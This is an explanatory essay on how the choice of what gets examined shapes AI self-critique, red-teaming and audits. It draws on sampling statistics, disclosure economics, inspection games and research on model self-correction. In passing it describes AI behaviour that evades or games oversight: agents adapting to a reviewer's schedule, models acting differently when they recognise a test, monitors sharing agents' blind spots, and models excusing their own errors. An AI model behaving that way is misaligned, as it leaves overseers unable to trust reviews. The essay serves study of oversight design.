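# Who chooses what gets examined in AI self-critique, red-teaming and audits

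## What is chosen in a review, and who can choose it?

Reviews of AI systems look for faults in what a system produces or in how its developer builds, tests and controls it. Almost every review covers only part of what it could, because the whole is too large for anyone to read, so somebody has to choose which part.

Suppose a company has 1,000 transcripts of an AI agent's work. An agent is a model that carries out tasks in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line, and each transcript contains the request, the agent's actions and their results. A reviewer has time to read 50 transcripts. The company could choose which 50. The reviewer could instead draw them at random, which gives every transcript a one-in-twenty chance of being read. Or a competitor, who stands to gain from an embarrassing discovery, could choose them. The reviewer might read all three sets with equal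 care and still form a different impression of the agent from each.

One in twenty is a high rate by the standards of AI companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects figures that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published about its most-used internal platform. Automated monitors there flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50. The monitors flag only one or two transcripts per thousand, so the weekly total must be between 50 and 100 million, and people read about one in every one to two million.

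Skilled reading does not make up for a bad selection, and financial auditors treat selection and reading as separate problems. *AS 2315*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard on sampling for auditors of American public companies, defines *sampling risk* as the possibility that the examined items lead the auditor to a different conclusion than the full set would. This risk shrinks as the sample grows. *Nonsampling risk* covers everything else, including the chance that an auditor examines a misstated document and fails to notice the error, which can happen even if the auditor reads all 1,000 records.

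Independence is more closely related to selection, and some writers treat the two together. In *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2025) judges an assessment's independence partly by whether the developer controls which systems are included, what questions assessors may ask and how much of the findings is published. The two are still worth separating, because a reviewer who takes no money from the company and has no wish to please it may still be reading 50 transcripts that the company chose. An employee can draw 50 at random, and if nobody tampers with the draw, the employee's loyalties don't affect which transcripts are selected, though they may affect how the employee reads them.

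Access determines what a reviewer can open, but someone with permission to open all 1,000 transcripts still has to choose which 50 to read. Reviewers with more freedom to choose may also have less access. In a later talk, *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (2025), Bogen observed that outsiders with no tie to a company can raise any issue they like but often can't see the technical details. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposed a template for reporting evaluations, with separate entries for the auditor's identity, the scope, the method and the access.

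The *target* is the thing a review examines, which is a transcript in the example but could also be a claim, a behaviour, a whole system or a decision. The *selector* is whoever chooses the targets, who may be someone other than the reviewer. The *frame* is the full list the selector chooses from, here the 1,000 transcripts. The *scope* is the set of limits on questions, dates, systems and documents that the parties set before the review begins, for instance that the reviewer will look only at coding work from March.

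### Three settings

In *self-critique*, a model assesses its own output. A developer may use this during training by having the model draft, criticise and rewrite an answer, then training on the rewritten version. In ordinary use, a model may also check an answer before the user sees it. The developer's instructions often set what to look for, such as false or dangerous statements, but the model usually decides which sentences to examine. If a long answer contains forty factual claims and the critique examines only three, the model that wrote the answer is also the only one that chose which claims to check.

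*Red-teaming* means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. Bogen distinguishes two aims that the term often covers. One is to find harms that nobody has foreseen, which requires a broad group of testers who are free to explore. The other is to test whether a particular safeguard works, which may call for specialists and a fixed protocol. When a company red-teams its own systems, it usually decides which version of the model the testers receive and which kinds of harm they should try to produce. The testers then choose the individual attacks.

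A *third-party audit* is an examination of a company or its systems by an outside organisation. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use the title term only for a demanding version, in which outsiders with deep access to non-public information verify a developer's safety and security claims and assess its practices against relevant standards. They judged in January 2026 that no such audits yet existed. Of the looser assessments that did exist, those involving non-public information typically ran on individually negotiated contracts, and developers could substantially influence their timing, scope and publication. The company and the auditor therefore tend to negotiate which systems and questions are open to examination, and the auditor chooses what to examine within those limits.

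### Four ways of choosing

In a *self-selected review*, the party under review chooses the targets. The term does not imply bad faith, and a company's staff do know things about their agent that no outsider knows. The company may pick 50 transcripts because they make it look good, because its staff understand them best, or because it wants help with them. But someone who reads only the final report cannot easily tell which of these motives was behind the choice.

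A *random review* draws its targets by lot from a stated frame, with known chances. The chances need not be equal. A draw that gives long transcripts twice the chance of short ones is still random, as long as the reviewer records the chances and adjusts for them afterwards. Knowing the chances lets the reviewer draw conclusions about the whole frame from the sample. In an example from the PCAOB's sampling standard, which happens to have the same proportions as the archive, an auditor takes every twentieth item from a list of 1,000, finds overstatements of $3,000 in the 50, and projects $60,000 for the whole list. Taking every twentieth item is random only if the starting point is also chosen by chance. If a company knows the reviewer will start at number 20, it can work out which 950 transcripts will go unread. The standard also accepts *haphazard* selection, in which an auditor picks items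 without any conscious pattern, but this is not a random review as defined here because nobody can state the chances.

An *adversarially assigned review* lets someone who gains from finding faults choose what gets examined. That could be a competitor, a lawyer for injured customers, a researcher who collects a bounty for each flaw, or a second AI model that earns reward in training for exposing the first model's errors. Hostile methods alone do not meet this definition. A red team that attacks only the systems on the company's list does not qualify, because the company chose the targets.

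Much everyday practice is instead *risk-targeted review*, which chooses what to examine by predicting where faults are likely. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the companion standard on evidence, auditors may single out items that look suspicious, unusual or prone to error, but they may not project the results to the rest of the list, because they picked those items for being unlike the rest. For AI transcripts, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests looking at runs that hit a limit or an error message, runs that only just passed or failed, and runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, which can mean that the agent found an unintended shortcut.

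Whoever forecasts which material is risky helps choose what gets reviewed. If the company's own monitor decides which of the 1,000 transcripts look risky, the review is risk-targeted and also, indirectly, self-selected. Pistillo and colleagues point out that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch. If so, the monitor could fail to flag the transcripts that most need a human reader.

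Real reviews mix these methods. An auditor may examine every item large enough to matter by itself and then sample the rest. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) studies software that scans transcripts for flaws in tests of AI agents. To measure how many violations the scanner caught, the researchers had people read a sample of the transcripts. They expected violations to be rare, so a simple random sample would have contained few. They aimed instead for 25 transcripts that the scanner had flagged and 25 that it had not, for each set of test tasks. Reading the flagged transcripts shows how often the scanner raises a false alarm, and reading the others may reveal violations it missed.

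The roughly 50 Anthropic transcripts that researchers read each week have already passed through two automated stages, according to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company's monitors scan all of the traffic in one category and as little as 0.02% in another, and a second stage then filters out false positives. For the imaginary archive, a sample of 50 could combine 20 transcripts flagged by a monitor, 20 drawn by lottery and 10 requested by a critic of the company. If a report gave only the total, readers couldn't tell what the result applies to.

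### Five points at which someone chooses

Picking 50 transcripts from 1,000 is the most visible choice in a review. Other choices come before it (what to ask and what belongs on the list) and after it (how to examine each transcript and what to publish). The table shows how the company in the example might make each choice with its own comfort in mind.

| Point of choice | What someone decides | Example from the archive |
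|---|---|---|
| Questions in scope | What the review may ask | The reviewer may ask whether the agent finished its tasks, but not whether it exceeded its permissions |
| Frame | What is on the list | The archive leaves out runs that ended in a crash |
| Items taken from the frame | Which targets the reviewer examines | Company staff pick the 50 transcripts |
| Test applied | How the reviewer examines a target, and what counts as a fault | A search for the word "error" replaces a full reading |
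| Findings published | What outsiders learn | The public summary describes 47 good transcripts and omits three bad ones |

Companies can openly limit the questions a review covers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a comparison of companies' published safety policies, reports that Anthropic committed to outside compliance reviews about once a year and restricted them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer working on those terms can establish whether the company followed its procedure, but whether the procedure makes anything safer is outside the review's scope, however the documents are selected.

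The choice of test can matter as much as the choice of transcripts. Dubois and colleagues describe searching for cases where agents had refused to carry out cybersecurity tasks. They first scanned the agents' messages for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The scan found a few refusals, but manual review found others that were worded differently. Two reviewers could report different numbers of refusals from the same 50 transcripts if one used the word list and the other read them in full. This is one reason Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and criteria instead of confirming those a company has already picked.

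Choices about scope and publication can also be made after a review has begun. Pistillo and colleagues cite an assessment of Anthropic by METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems. Redactions covered most of the decisive evidence, and a planned check on how much computing power went to safety work was dropped partway through.

A defect in the frame is harder to see than any of these, because it can be present even when the draw is fair. Suppose the company removes 200 of the 1,000 transcripts before the reviewer arrives, and the reviewer draws 50 at random from the remaining 800. Each of the 800 has a one-in-sixteen chance of selection, while the 200 have none. If ten of the original transcripts contain a serious fault and eight of them are among the 200, a reviewer who read all 800 would find at most two. The reviewer can truthfully call the selection random, and the result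 does hold for the 800. But the company chose which 200 to leave out, so the selection as a whole is partly random and partly the company's own.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Dubois and colleagues treat removing incomplete runs as an ordinary step in preparing logs, and for many purposes it is. It becomes a problem if the agent does damage in the runs that break off. Records can also go missing because of a software fault. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that, from May 2025 to April 2026, switched off Anthropic's filters for biological-weapons content on traffic from its human feedback platforms. It also stopped the logging of anything those filters would have flagged. A reviewer who sampled at random from the log of flagged exchanges during those months could not have found one from that traffic,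 however large the sample.

Accountants check the list against a source that would contain the missing items. According to the PCAOB's sampling standard, an auditor cannot discover omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. To find sales that a company never recorded, the auditor might start from its shipping documents. The PCAOB also requires auditors who rely on information from the company to test whether that information is accurate and complete, or to test the company's controls over its accuracy and completeness. For the archive, a reviewer might use bills for computing time, which could show that there were 1,000 runs when the archive holds only 800 transcripts.

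Reviewers sometimes discover by accident that their search left something out. Anthropic had searched its transcripts for incidents in which models under evaluation had internet access, but the search missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the omission in August 2026 while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and the missed set contained a fourth incident. The company then expanded the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for a second review.

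## How much does a clean result prove under each way of choosing?

A clean result is evidence against faults only if a faulty archive would probably have failed the same review. To isolate the effect of selection, this example assumes that the list of 1,000 transcripts is complete and that the reviewer recognizes every seriously faulty transcript they open. The archive contains either 20 such transcripts or none, which seem equally likely beforehand. The reviewer reads 50 transcripts and finds nothing wrong.

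By Bayes' rule, the odds that the archive is faulty after a piece of evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by the probability of that evidence if the archive is faulty and divided by its probability if the archive is sound. A sound archive always passes, so after a pass the divisor is 1 and the new odds are the old odds times the probability that a faulty archive would pass.

With a random draw, the first transcript is clean with probability 980/1,000, the second with probability 979/999, and so on down to 931/951 for the fiftieth. The product of these fifty fractions is about 0.355. The odds of a faulty archive fall from 1:1 to 0.355:1, a probability of 0.355/1.355, or about 26%.

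If the company chooses the transcripts, knows which ones are faulty and wants a clean result, the review will come back clean whether or not the archive is faulty, because even a faulty archive contains 980 clean transcripts. The probability therefore stays at 50%. The clean result shows only that the archive contains at least 50 clean transcripts, and the company could get it even if the other 950 were faulty.

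An informed opponent might find a fault 90% of the time when there is one. A faulty archive would then pass one time in ten, and a clean result would lower the probability of a fault to 0.1/1.1, or about 9%.

| Who chooses the 50 transcripts | How often a faulty archive passes | Probability of a faulty archive after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| The company, informed and wanting a clean result | 100% | 50% |
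| A lottery | 35.5% | 26% |
| An opponent who finds an existing fault 90% of the time | 10% | 9% |

The lottery's 35.5% follows from arithmetic, while the other two pass rates are assumptions about people. If the company's staff cannot tell faulty transcripts from clean ones and choose for reasons unrelated to faults, their selection works like a lottery. A reader who thinks it equally likely that they chose knowingly or blindly should end at about 40%. An opponent who finds a fault only 30% of the time leaves the reader at 41%, worse than the lottery. To beat the lottery, the opponent has to find a fault more than 64.5% of the time.

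The starting estimate matters too. Someone who initially put the chance of a faulty archive at 10% would, after a clean result, put it at about 4% with the lottery, 1% with the opponent's search, and still 10% with the company's selection. Careless reading weakens any of these results. If the reviewer notices only half of the faults that come up, a faulty archive passes the lottery about 60% of the time, and the chance that the archive is faulty after a clean result is 38% instead of 26%.

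When the company chooses which transcripts to share, reading more of them does not correct the bias. The company could hand over 500 clean transcripts as easily as 50, and the probability would still be 50%. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) describes a real case of a large sample with this weakness. A company ran 111 randomised trials of an energy-saving programme with American utilities, covering more than eight million people. The early trials tended to take place at sites where the programme worked especially well, and the measured effect declined at later sites, so the average effect for the whole population was hard to infer despite the size of the sample.

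### What a random draw can rule out

The calculation for the lottery has a simpler general form. If a share p of the transcripts is faulty, one random draw misses the faults with probability 1 − p. Independent draws multiply, so n draws all miss with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of finding at least one fault is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.02 and n = 50, this comes to 63.6%. The exact figure for the archive is 64.5%, slightly higher because the reviewer never draws the same transcript twice. The difference is negligible when the frame is much larger than the sample.

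Faults can be clustered without weakening a random sample, as long as the transcripts are drawn independently, or nearly so. If all 20 faulty transcripts come from a single bad day, 50 transcripts drawn one by one from the whole archive still include at least one of them 64.5% of the time. But a reviewer might save effort by choosing one day at random and reading everything from it. If the archive covers 20 days with 50 transcripts each, that reviewer misses the bad day 19 times out of 20, even though each transcript still has a one-in-twenty chance of selection. Faults from a buggy tool or a bad model update could easily cluster like this.

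The formula can also run backwards, from a clean result to the fault rates that it rules out. The usual convention is to rule out any rate at which a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. The boundary is where (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the statistical rule of three, fifty clean transcripts put the 95% upper bound on the fault rate at about 6%, so an archive with 50 or so faulty transcripts is still compatible with the result. If the rate were higher than 6%, fewer than one such review in twenty would come back clean. This is different from a 95% probability that the rate is below 6%, which would depend on what the reader believed beforehand.

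Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 clean transcripts, and lowering it to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Suppose the 50 or so transcripts that people at Anthropic read each week were a random draw from the 100,000 flagged ones. If all 50 were clean, as many as 6,000 of that week's flagged transcripts could still contain a serious fault. A full year of clean weeks, with 2,600 transcripts read, would lower this to about 115 a week, provided that the fault rate stayed the same all year. The rate may well change, because companies keep changing their models, and a clean draw from March's transcripts provides no evidence by itself about a model released in April.

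Random review is worst at finding rare faults. If exactly one of the archive's 1,000 transcripts is faulty, a random draw of 50 misses it 95% of the time. For a reviewer who started out thinking there was a 50% chance that such a transcript existed, a clean result lowers that to only 48.7%. The reviewer would have to read 500 transcripts for an even chance of finding it. How much this matters depends on the fault. A reader who wants to know how often an agent writes sloppy code needs a rate, and one missed example changes it little. But if the agent once erased the logs of its own actions, that transcript may be the most important in the archive.

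### Why silence should count as bad news

Suppose the company could hand over as many transcripts as it liked, rather than exactly 50, and the reader could check them all. A company with a sound archive would then hand over all 1,000 to prove that the archive was sound. If the company handed over only 50, the reader should therefore raise the probability of a faulty archive from 50% to nearly 100%.

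Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, worked out a general version of this argument. A salesman has several pieces of data about a product and may withhold any of them but cannot misreport them. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect withholding, the buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that anything withheld is very unfavourable. The salesman then does best to disclose everything. Sanford Grossman reached a similar conclusion the same year, and economists now call this process *unravelling*.

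Suppose ten companies have archives containing from 0 to 9 faulty transcripts, a different number for each, and each company knows its own number. If all of them stay silent, the public assumes the average, 4.5, for each. The companies with four or fewer faults publish to show they are better than that. The public now assumes 7 for each company still silent, so the companies with five and six publish as well. That raises the average among the silent to 8, and the company with seven publishes. The company with eight follows, since otherwise the public would assume it had 8.5. Only the company with nine stays silent, and the public can infer that it has the most faults.

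This breaks down if the audience doesn't know whether there is anything to disclose. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. Dye's explanation is that investors cannot tell a manager who is hiding a bad forecast from one who has no forecast.

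A small calculation shows how much room this creates. Let a safety test produce scores from 0 to 100, all equally likely, with high scores being good. There is a chance h that a company has run the test, and the public can't find out whether it has. A company with a score will publish it if it is better than what the public assumes about silent companies. The cut-off t is therefore the average score of the silent group, which mixes untested companies (average 50) with tested ones that scored below t (average t/2):

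t = [(1 − h) × 50 + h × (t/100) × (t/2)] / [(1 − h) + h × (t/100)].

If half of all companies have run the test, the cut-off t is about 41, so a company that scores 30 can stay silent and be treated as if it had scored about 41. If 90% have run it, the cut-off falls to 24, and at 99% it falls to 9. It reaches zero only when everyone is known to have run the test, which is Milgrom's case.

Dye's later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, gives each investor some chance of learning whether the firm holds information. The higher that chance, the less the firm withholds. Costs can also stop the unravelling. When disclosure is costly in the model in *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023), managers disclose only sufficiently good news, even if everyone knows that they are informed. Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011) point out that firms receive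 several pieces of news over time, so a manager deciding whether to release one has to consider what might arrive next. An AI developer with a disappointing result could likewise wait to see whether the next version does better.

AI developers fit Dye's assumptions better than Milgrom's. An outsider who sees no published result for a dangerous capability usually can't tell whether the developer ran the test and disliked the result or never ran it. A public register of planned tests, written before the results come in, would remove much of this ambiguity by making gaps in the published results visible, as a complete frame does for transcripts.

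Milgrom's assumptions have a further problem that a register would not solve. The reader in the example has time for only 50 transcripts. If the company hands over all 1,000, it withholds nothing, but someone else must then choose which 50 to read, and the 20 faulty ones may still go unread.

### When a selected sample informs more than a random one

A reader who knows that the company picked its best results can allow for that. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) shows that the highest results from a larger pool are then sometimes more informative than the same number of random results.

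In the simplest version, an evaluator has to accept or reject something of unknown quality. Each result equals the true quality plus random noise. Someone who wants acceptance looks at k results and shows the evaluator the highest. The evaluator knows k and the shape of the noise.

Selection pushes the result upwards, but the evaluator can correct for that by demanding a higher score. How much the evaluator learns about true quality depends on how selection changes the spread. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the best of ten results has a standard deviation of about 0.59, so the evaluator learns more from it than from one result drawn at random. Exponential noise has a longer upper tail, and selection raises the standard deviation from 1 to 1.24, so the evaluator learns less from the best of ten than from a random draw.

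Di Tillio and colleagues found exactly when a larger pool helps an evaluator who sees a single reported result. It always helps if the logarithm of −log F is concave and always hurts if that function is convex, where F is the cumulative distribution of the noise (the probability that the noise falls below a given value). The Gumbel distribution is the boundary case. Selection then raises every result by a constant without changing the shape of the distribution, so the evaluator neither gains nor loses. The condition for a larger pool to help is somewhat stricter with several reported results, but normal noise still meets it. With normal noise, the evaluator learns the true quality exactly in the limit as the pool grows.

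One example is the French *agrégation*, a competitive exam for teachers in which candidates draw two subjects at random and choose the one they prefer. An examiner who knows the candidate had a choice can mark more strictly, and may learn more about the candidate than from a subject assigned at random.

The company's hand-picked transcripts taught the reader nothing because the 20 faulty transcripts in the archive have no effect on the other 980. The best 50 look the same whether or not the faulty ones exist, and the reader cannot correct for that. In the examination, by contrast, a better candidate is better at everything, so even the best answer reflects overall ability. A favourable hand-picked result could therefore help show how capable an agent generally is, but it gives little reassurance that the agent never did something dangerous.

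The same three economists had earlier studied pass-or-fail results. In *Persuasion Bias in Science*, an evaluator who needs strong evidence before accepting is worse off when the researcher picks favourable sites or reports only favourable outcomes. An evaluator who is already inclined to accept can gain from hand-picked sites, because a bad result from a site the researcher chose is particularly convincing. By the same reasoning, a reader should be alarmed if even one of the 50 transcripts the company chose is faulty.

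In *Strategic Sample Selection*, an evaluator gains from seeing the best of several normally distributed results, but loses if someone discards every result below a cut-off and then draws at random from the rest, even if the evaluator knows the cut-off. A company does the same kind of thing when it deletes its worst transcripts and then honestly picks at random from those that remain.

The paper also covers selection by two opposed parties, using jury selection as the example. The prosecution strikes the jurors most favourable to the defendant, the defence strikes an equal number of the least favourable, and the judge hears from the one in the middle. If the noise is normally distributed, this middle opinion is more accurate than a random juror's. The middle of three has a standard deviation of 0.67, compared with 1 for a single draw. A company and a critic could strike transcripts in the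 same way. This would give a fair picture of the agent's typical work, but the company would strike the worst transcripts first.

Limiting how many results a researcher may show can even help the evaluator. If tests take little effort and the noise is normally distributed, a researcher who may show only one result has reason to run many tests to find a good one. The evaluator benefits from that searching and has to read only one result. Di Tillio and colleagues show that this can be better for the evaluator than a random sample of any size, and better than full disclosure, once the effort of reading is included.

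All of these gains depend on the evaluator knowing, or correctly inferring, the size of the pool. An AI developer can run the same evaluation many times with different prompts or settings and publish the best score, and outsiders rarely know how many runs there were. With Gumbel noise, any uncertainty about the pool's size makes the evaluator strictly worse off. The paper leaves the general effect of such uncertainty as an open problem, but a 2018 version works through a case with normal noise in which the pool is equally likely to contain one result or two. In that case, the evaluator often still does better than with a single random result, though not when strongly inclined to accept from the start.

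An evaluator who doesn't suspect selection at all is in more danger. As the hidden pool grows, they end up accepting almost everything and decide no better than they would with no evidence. Experimental subjects may behave somewhat like this. Degan, Li and Xie (2023), also titled *Persuasion Bias in Science*, ran a laboratory version in which a researcher privately learns something about one of two sites and then chooses where to run a trial. Participants playing researchers selected as the theory predicted, but those playing evaluators departed from it significantly. The researchers always gained from being able to manipulate the sample, whereas in the theory they sometimes lose.

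### Checking one claim out of several

The company could make claims about the transcripts instead of handing them over, and let the reviewer check a few of those claims. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) studied the smallest version of this problem in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*. A speaker wants a listener to accept a request. Whether the listener should accept depends on two facts that only the speaker knows, and the listener can check just one of them.

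In one of their examples, an employer should hire an applicant only if the applicant did well in both of two previous jobs, but has time to call only one former employer. Suppose the four combinations of good and bad performance are equally likely. If the applicant chooses whom to call, everyone who did well in at least one job gets hired, so the employer is wrong about two of the four types. If the applicant must first describe both jobs and the employer then tosses a coin to decide whom to call, an applicant who did badly in one job is hired only half the time. The expected error rate falls from 50% of applicants to 25%.

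Any rule makes at least one mistake among these three applicants: one who did well in both jobs, one who did well only in the first, and one who did well only in the second. The other two can say whatever the fully qualified applicant says to get hired, and a single call can expose at most one of them. The employer must either turn away the good applicant or let at least one of the others through. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that the probabilities of a mistake over any such trio add up to at least one, and they use this to find the best rule for the general problem. When there are two facts and finitely many types of speaker, the listener needs no randomness beyond a fair coin.

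Sometimes the listener should let the speaker choose which fact to show. Suppose a request rests on two facts, each a number between 0 and 1 with all values equally likely, and deserves acceptance when they add up to at least 1. If the listener checks one at random, the decision is wrong 25% of the time. If the speaker shows either number and the listener accepts when it is at least 2/3, the error rate falls to about 17%, the lowest possible. A high value on one fact makes up for a low value on the other, so the speaker's better fact is informative about the total.

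Safety claims are usually more like the job example, since 49 harmless transcripts don't make up for one in which the agent did serious damage. There are also mixed cases, such as a request that deserves acceptance when at least two of three equally uncertain claims are true. The best rule then has the speaker name two claims and the listener check one of them at random. It is wrong 18.75% of the time, compared with 25% for the best rule without randomness.

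The coin toss helps only if the speaker commits to the claims first. A model reviewing its own forty-claim answer, for instance, would have to state which claims it stands behind before anyone randomly picked which to check. Glazer and Rubinstein also assume that the listener knows how common each type of speaker is, and that a check always reveals the truth. Neither assumption is safe for a new AI system. Their listener also cannot punish a lie, so a company with one faulty transcript loses nothing by declaring all 1,000 clean, and a random check of 50 would miss the faulty one 95% of the time.

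### When the reviewed party can adapt

In the job example, a hiring manager who always called the first former employer would make no more mistakes than one who tossed a coin to decide whom to call, since the applicant can't change the past. But a company or an AI agent that knows in advance what a reviewer will look at can behave well there and badly elsewhere. Game theorists study this situation in *inspection games*, which they developed partly for arms control, where inspectors can visit only some of the sites where a country might break a treaty.

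Suppose an agent is trying to do harm, and a reviewer can watch only one kind of work each week but stops any harm there. An uncaught fault does three units of damage in coding and one in web browsing. If the reviewer always watches coding, the agent moves to browsing and does one unit of damage a week. Choosing by coin toss is worse, because the agent sticks to coding, escapes half the time and does 1.5 units on average. The reviewer does best by choosing at random each week, with a three-in-four chance of watching coding. A coding fault then escapes a quarter of the time and a browsing fault three-quarters of the time, so both do 0.75 units on average and the agent gains nothing by switching. The reviewer watches the more dangerous work more often, but the agent can never count on the other work going unwatched.

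Inspections can also deter violations. Suppose a violation brings a gain g if it goes undetected and a loss L if it is detected. If the probability of detection is q, the violator comes out ahead on average only when (1 − q) × g is greater than q × L, which means q is less than g/(g + L). At the archive's one-in-twenty rate of reading, the loss has to be more than nineteen times the gain to deter a single violation.

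Reviews take effort, so if the company always behaved, the reviewer would have no reason to keep looking, and the company could then gain from misconduct again. Without some commitment, the stable outcome is that the reviewer sometimes looks and the company sometimes cheats. A reviewer does better if it can publicly bind itself to an inspection rate just above the threshold, because the company then has no reason to cheat even though it knows the rate.

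The draw has to stay secret until the behaviour is over. Di Tillio and colleagues recount that some investigators in medical trials held sealed envelopes up to the light to see which treatment the next patient would get. Reported treatment effects were about 40% larger in trials with poorly concealed allocation than in properly randomised ones. For AI agents, drawing transcripts from logs after the work is finished keeps the draw secret fairly well. Tests staged in advance do so less reliably, because a model that recognises a test can behave differently during it.

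The deterrence argument also assumes that whoever is being reviewed cares about the penalty. A company can lose customers or a licence, but it's less clear what would count as a loss for a model. Its developer can retrain it when a review finds a fault, though this may teach the model to avoid detection instead of misconduct. Many faults also involve no strategy. An agent that deletes the wrong folder because it misread an instruction isn't responding to the reviewer's schedule, so a reviewer who can predict well where such mistakes happen can find more of them than by choosing at random.

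## What happens when a model chooses what to criticise in its own work?

In self-critique, a model usually produces an answer, looks for faults in it, and then rates or revises it. A developer can have the model do all of this in one response, ask for the review as a follow-up in the same conversation, or paste the answer into a new conversation for review.

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) contains the instructions for the second step of one such system. The model is given a question and a proposed answer, and is told to act as a strict and sceptical critic. It should check whether the reasoning supports the conclusion and whether the answer addresses the exact question. It may flag an error only if it can name a specific factual mistake or logical fallacy. If the answer seems correct, it should write "No errors found."

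The prompt doesn't specify which statements to examine. A critic could therefore write "No errors found" after checking all forty claims in a long answer or only three of them, and the reader couldn't tell how many it had checked.

A faulty claim can survive self-critique because the model never examined it, or because the model examined it and excused the fault. Having someone else choose what the model examines may help in the first case, but in the second the model may still excuse the fault when someone points it out. The two cases are hard to tell apart from outside because the model reports no fault in either.

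### Failing to look

A test of whether a model overlooks its own errors has to rule out ignorance, since a model can't correct an error it doesn't understand. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) does this by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer, such as that one plus one is three. In the other, the wrong answer is in the model's own reply, as if the model had just written it, and the model continues from there without being asked to check anything. If the model corrects the user's error but leaves the identical error in its own reply, it had the knowledge to correct it and didn't use it.

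Tsui calls the gap the *self-correction blind spot* and defines it as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message),

where accuracy is the share of problems on which the model ends up with the right answer. A model that recovers from 80% of the errors in users' messages and 20% of those in its own replies has a blind spot of 75%. The problems ranged from 286 trivial questions to 448 mathematical solutions in which language models had made genuine mistakes. Across 14 open-source models, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Two closed models from Anthropic also had one, of 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

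All 14 were non-reasoning models, which answer without first writing out a long chain of working. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average. The table shows the average share of problems that three of the models got right when the error was in their own reply, alongside the results for a reasoning version of each.

| Model | Nothing added | "Wait" added | Reasoning version |
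|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

The word "Wait" contains no information about where the error is or what kind it is. The models could find the error once something made them look again, so most of the blind spot comes from overlooking errors they are able to find.

Tsui traces this blind spot to training data. Developers fine-tune ordinary chat models on polished answers, and the typical example contains no words like "wait" or "hold on". In two large collections of reasoning examples, the medians were 30 and 170 such words per example. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Tsui also found that the internal activity of two small models differed consistently depending on whether the same error appeared in the user's message or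 in the model's reply. Shifting the activity towards the user-message pattern made the models correct more of their own errors, although the text stayed the same.

Tsui planted the errors behind the 64.5% figure, so it does not estimate how often models miss their own mistakes in ordinary use. Tsui also took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as a user's text. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of these errors, so they knew enough to catch at least that share. The test cannot show whether they missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge or because they overlooked them.

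The result also doesn't hold for the reasoning models that most developers now offer as their flagships. Tsui found that their blind spot was small and sometimes negative. For example, on school mathematics, one of them recovered from 91.6% of the errors in its own reply, compared with 88.9% of those in the user's message.

But a model can recover from an error without criticising it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted errors in the written working of reasoning models. On school mathematics, DeepSeek's R1 models left the error in their working but still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They openly corrected it in fewer than 6%. Another reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, openly recovered in 42.7% of cases on similar problems and in 81.9% on a harder set. Someone who reads an R1 model's working as a record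 of its self-review would therefore find an uncriticised false step, even where the model had somehow got past it.

Reasoning models can also do badly when asked outright for a review. In *RiddleBench* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ 32B, asked whether flawed reasoning was sound, flagged the flaws in another model's reasoning 44.1% of the time and in its own 17.3%. The model was judging different texts in the two cases, so the gap may not be favouritism. Whatever led it into a mistake could also stop it from seeing the mistake afterwards. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a related finding by Li, that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones do, because the errors that strong models still make are deeper. To measure favouritism, an experiment has to keep the text the same and change only whose work it appears to be.

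### Looking and excusing

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, ran that experiment with ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (the paper's list has eleven names). They asked each model to judge a piece of code or an action, such as forwarding an email, in three formats. In the baseline format, the user presents the item in a new conversation. In the *previous-turn* format, the item is presented as something the model did earlier in the conversation, and the user then asks for a rating. In the *same-turn* format, the model produces the item and rates it in a single response. *Self-attribution bias* is the tendency to rate the same item better when the format implies that it is the model's own.

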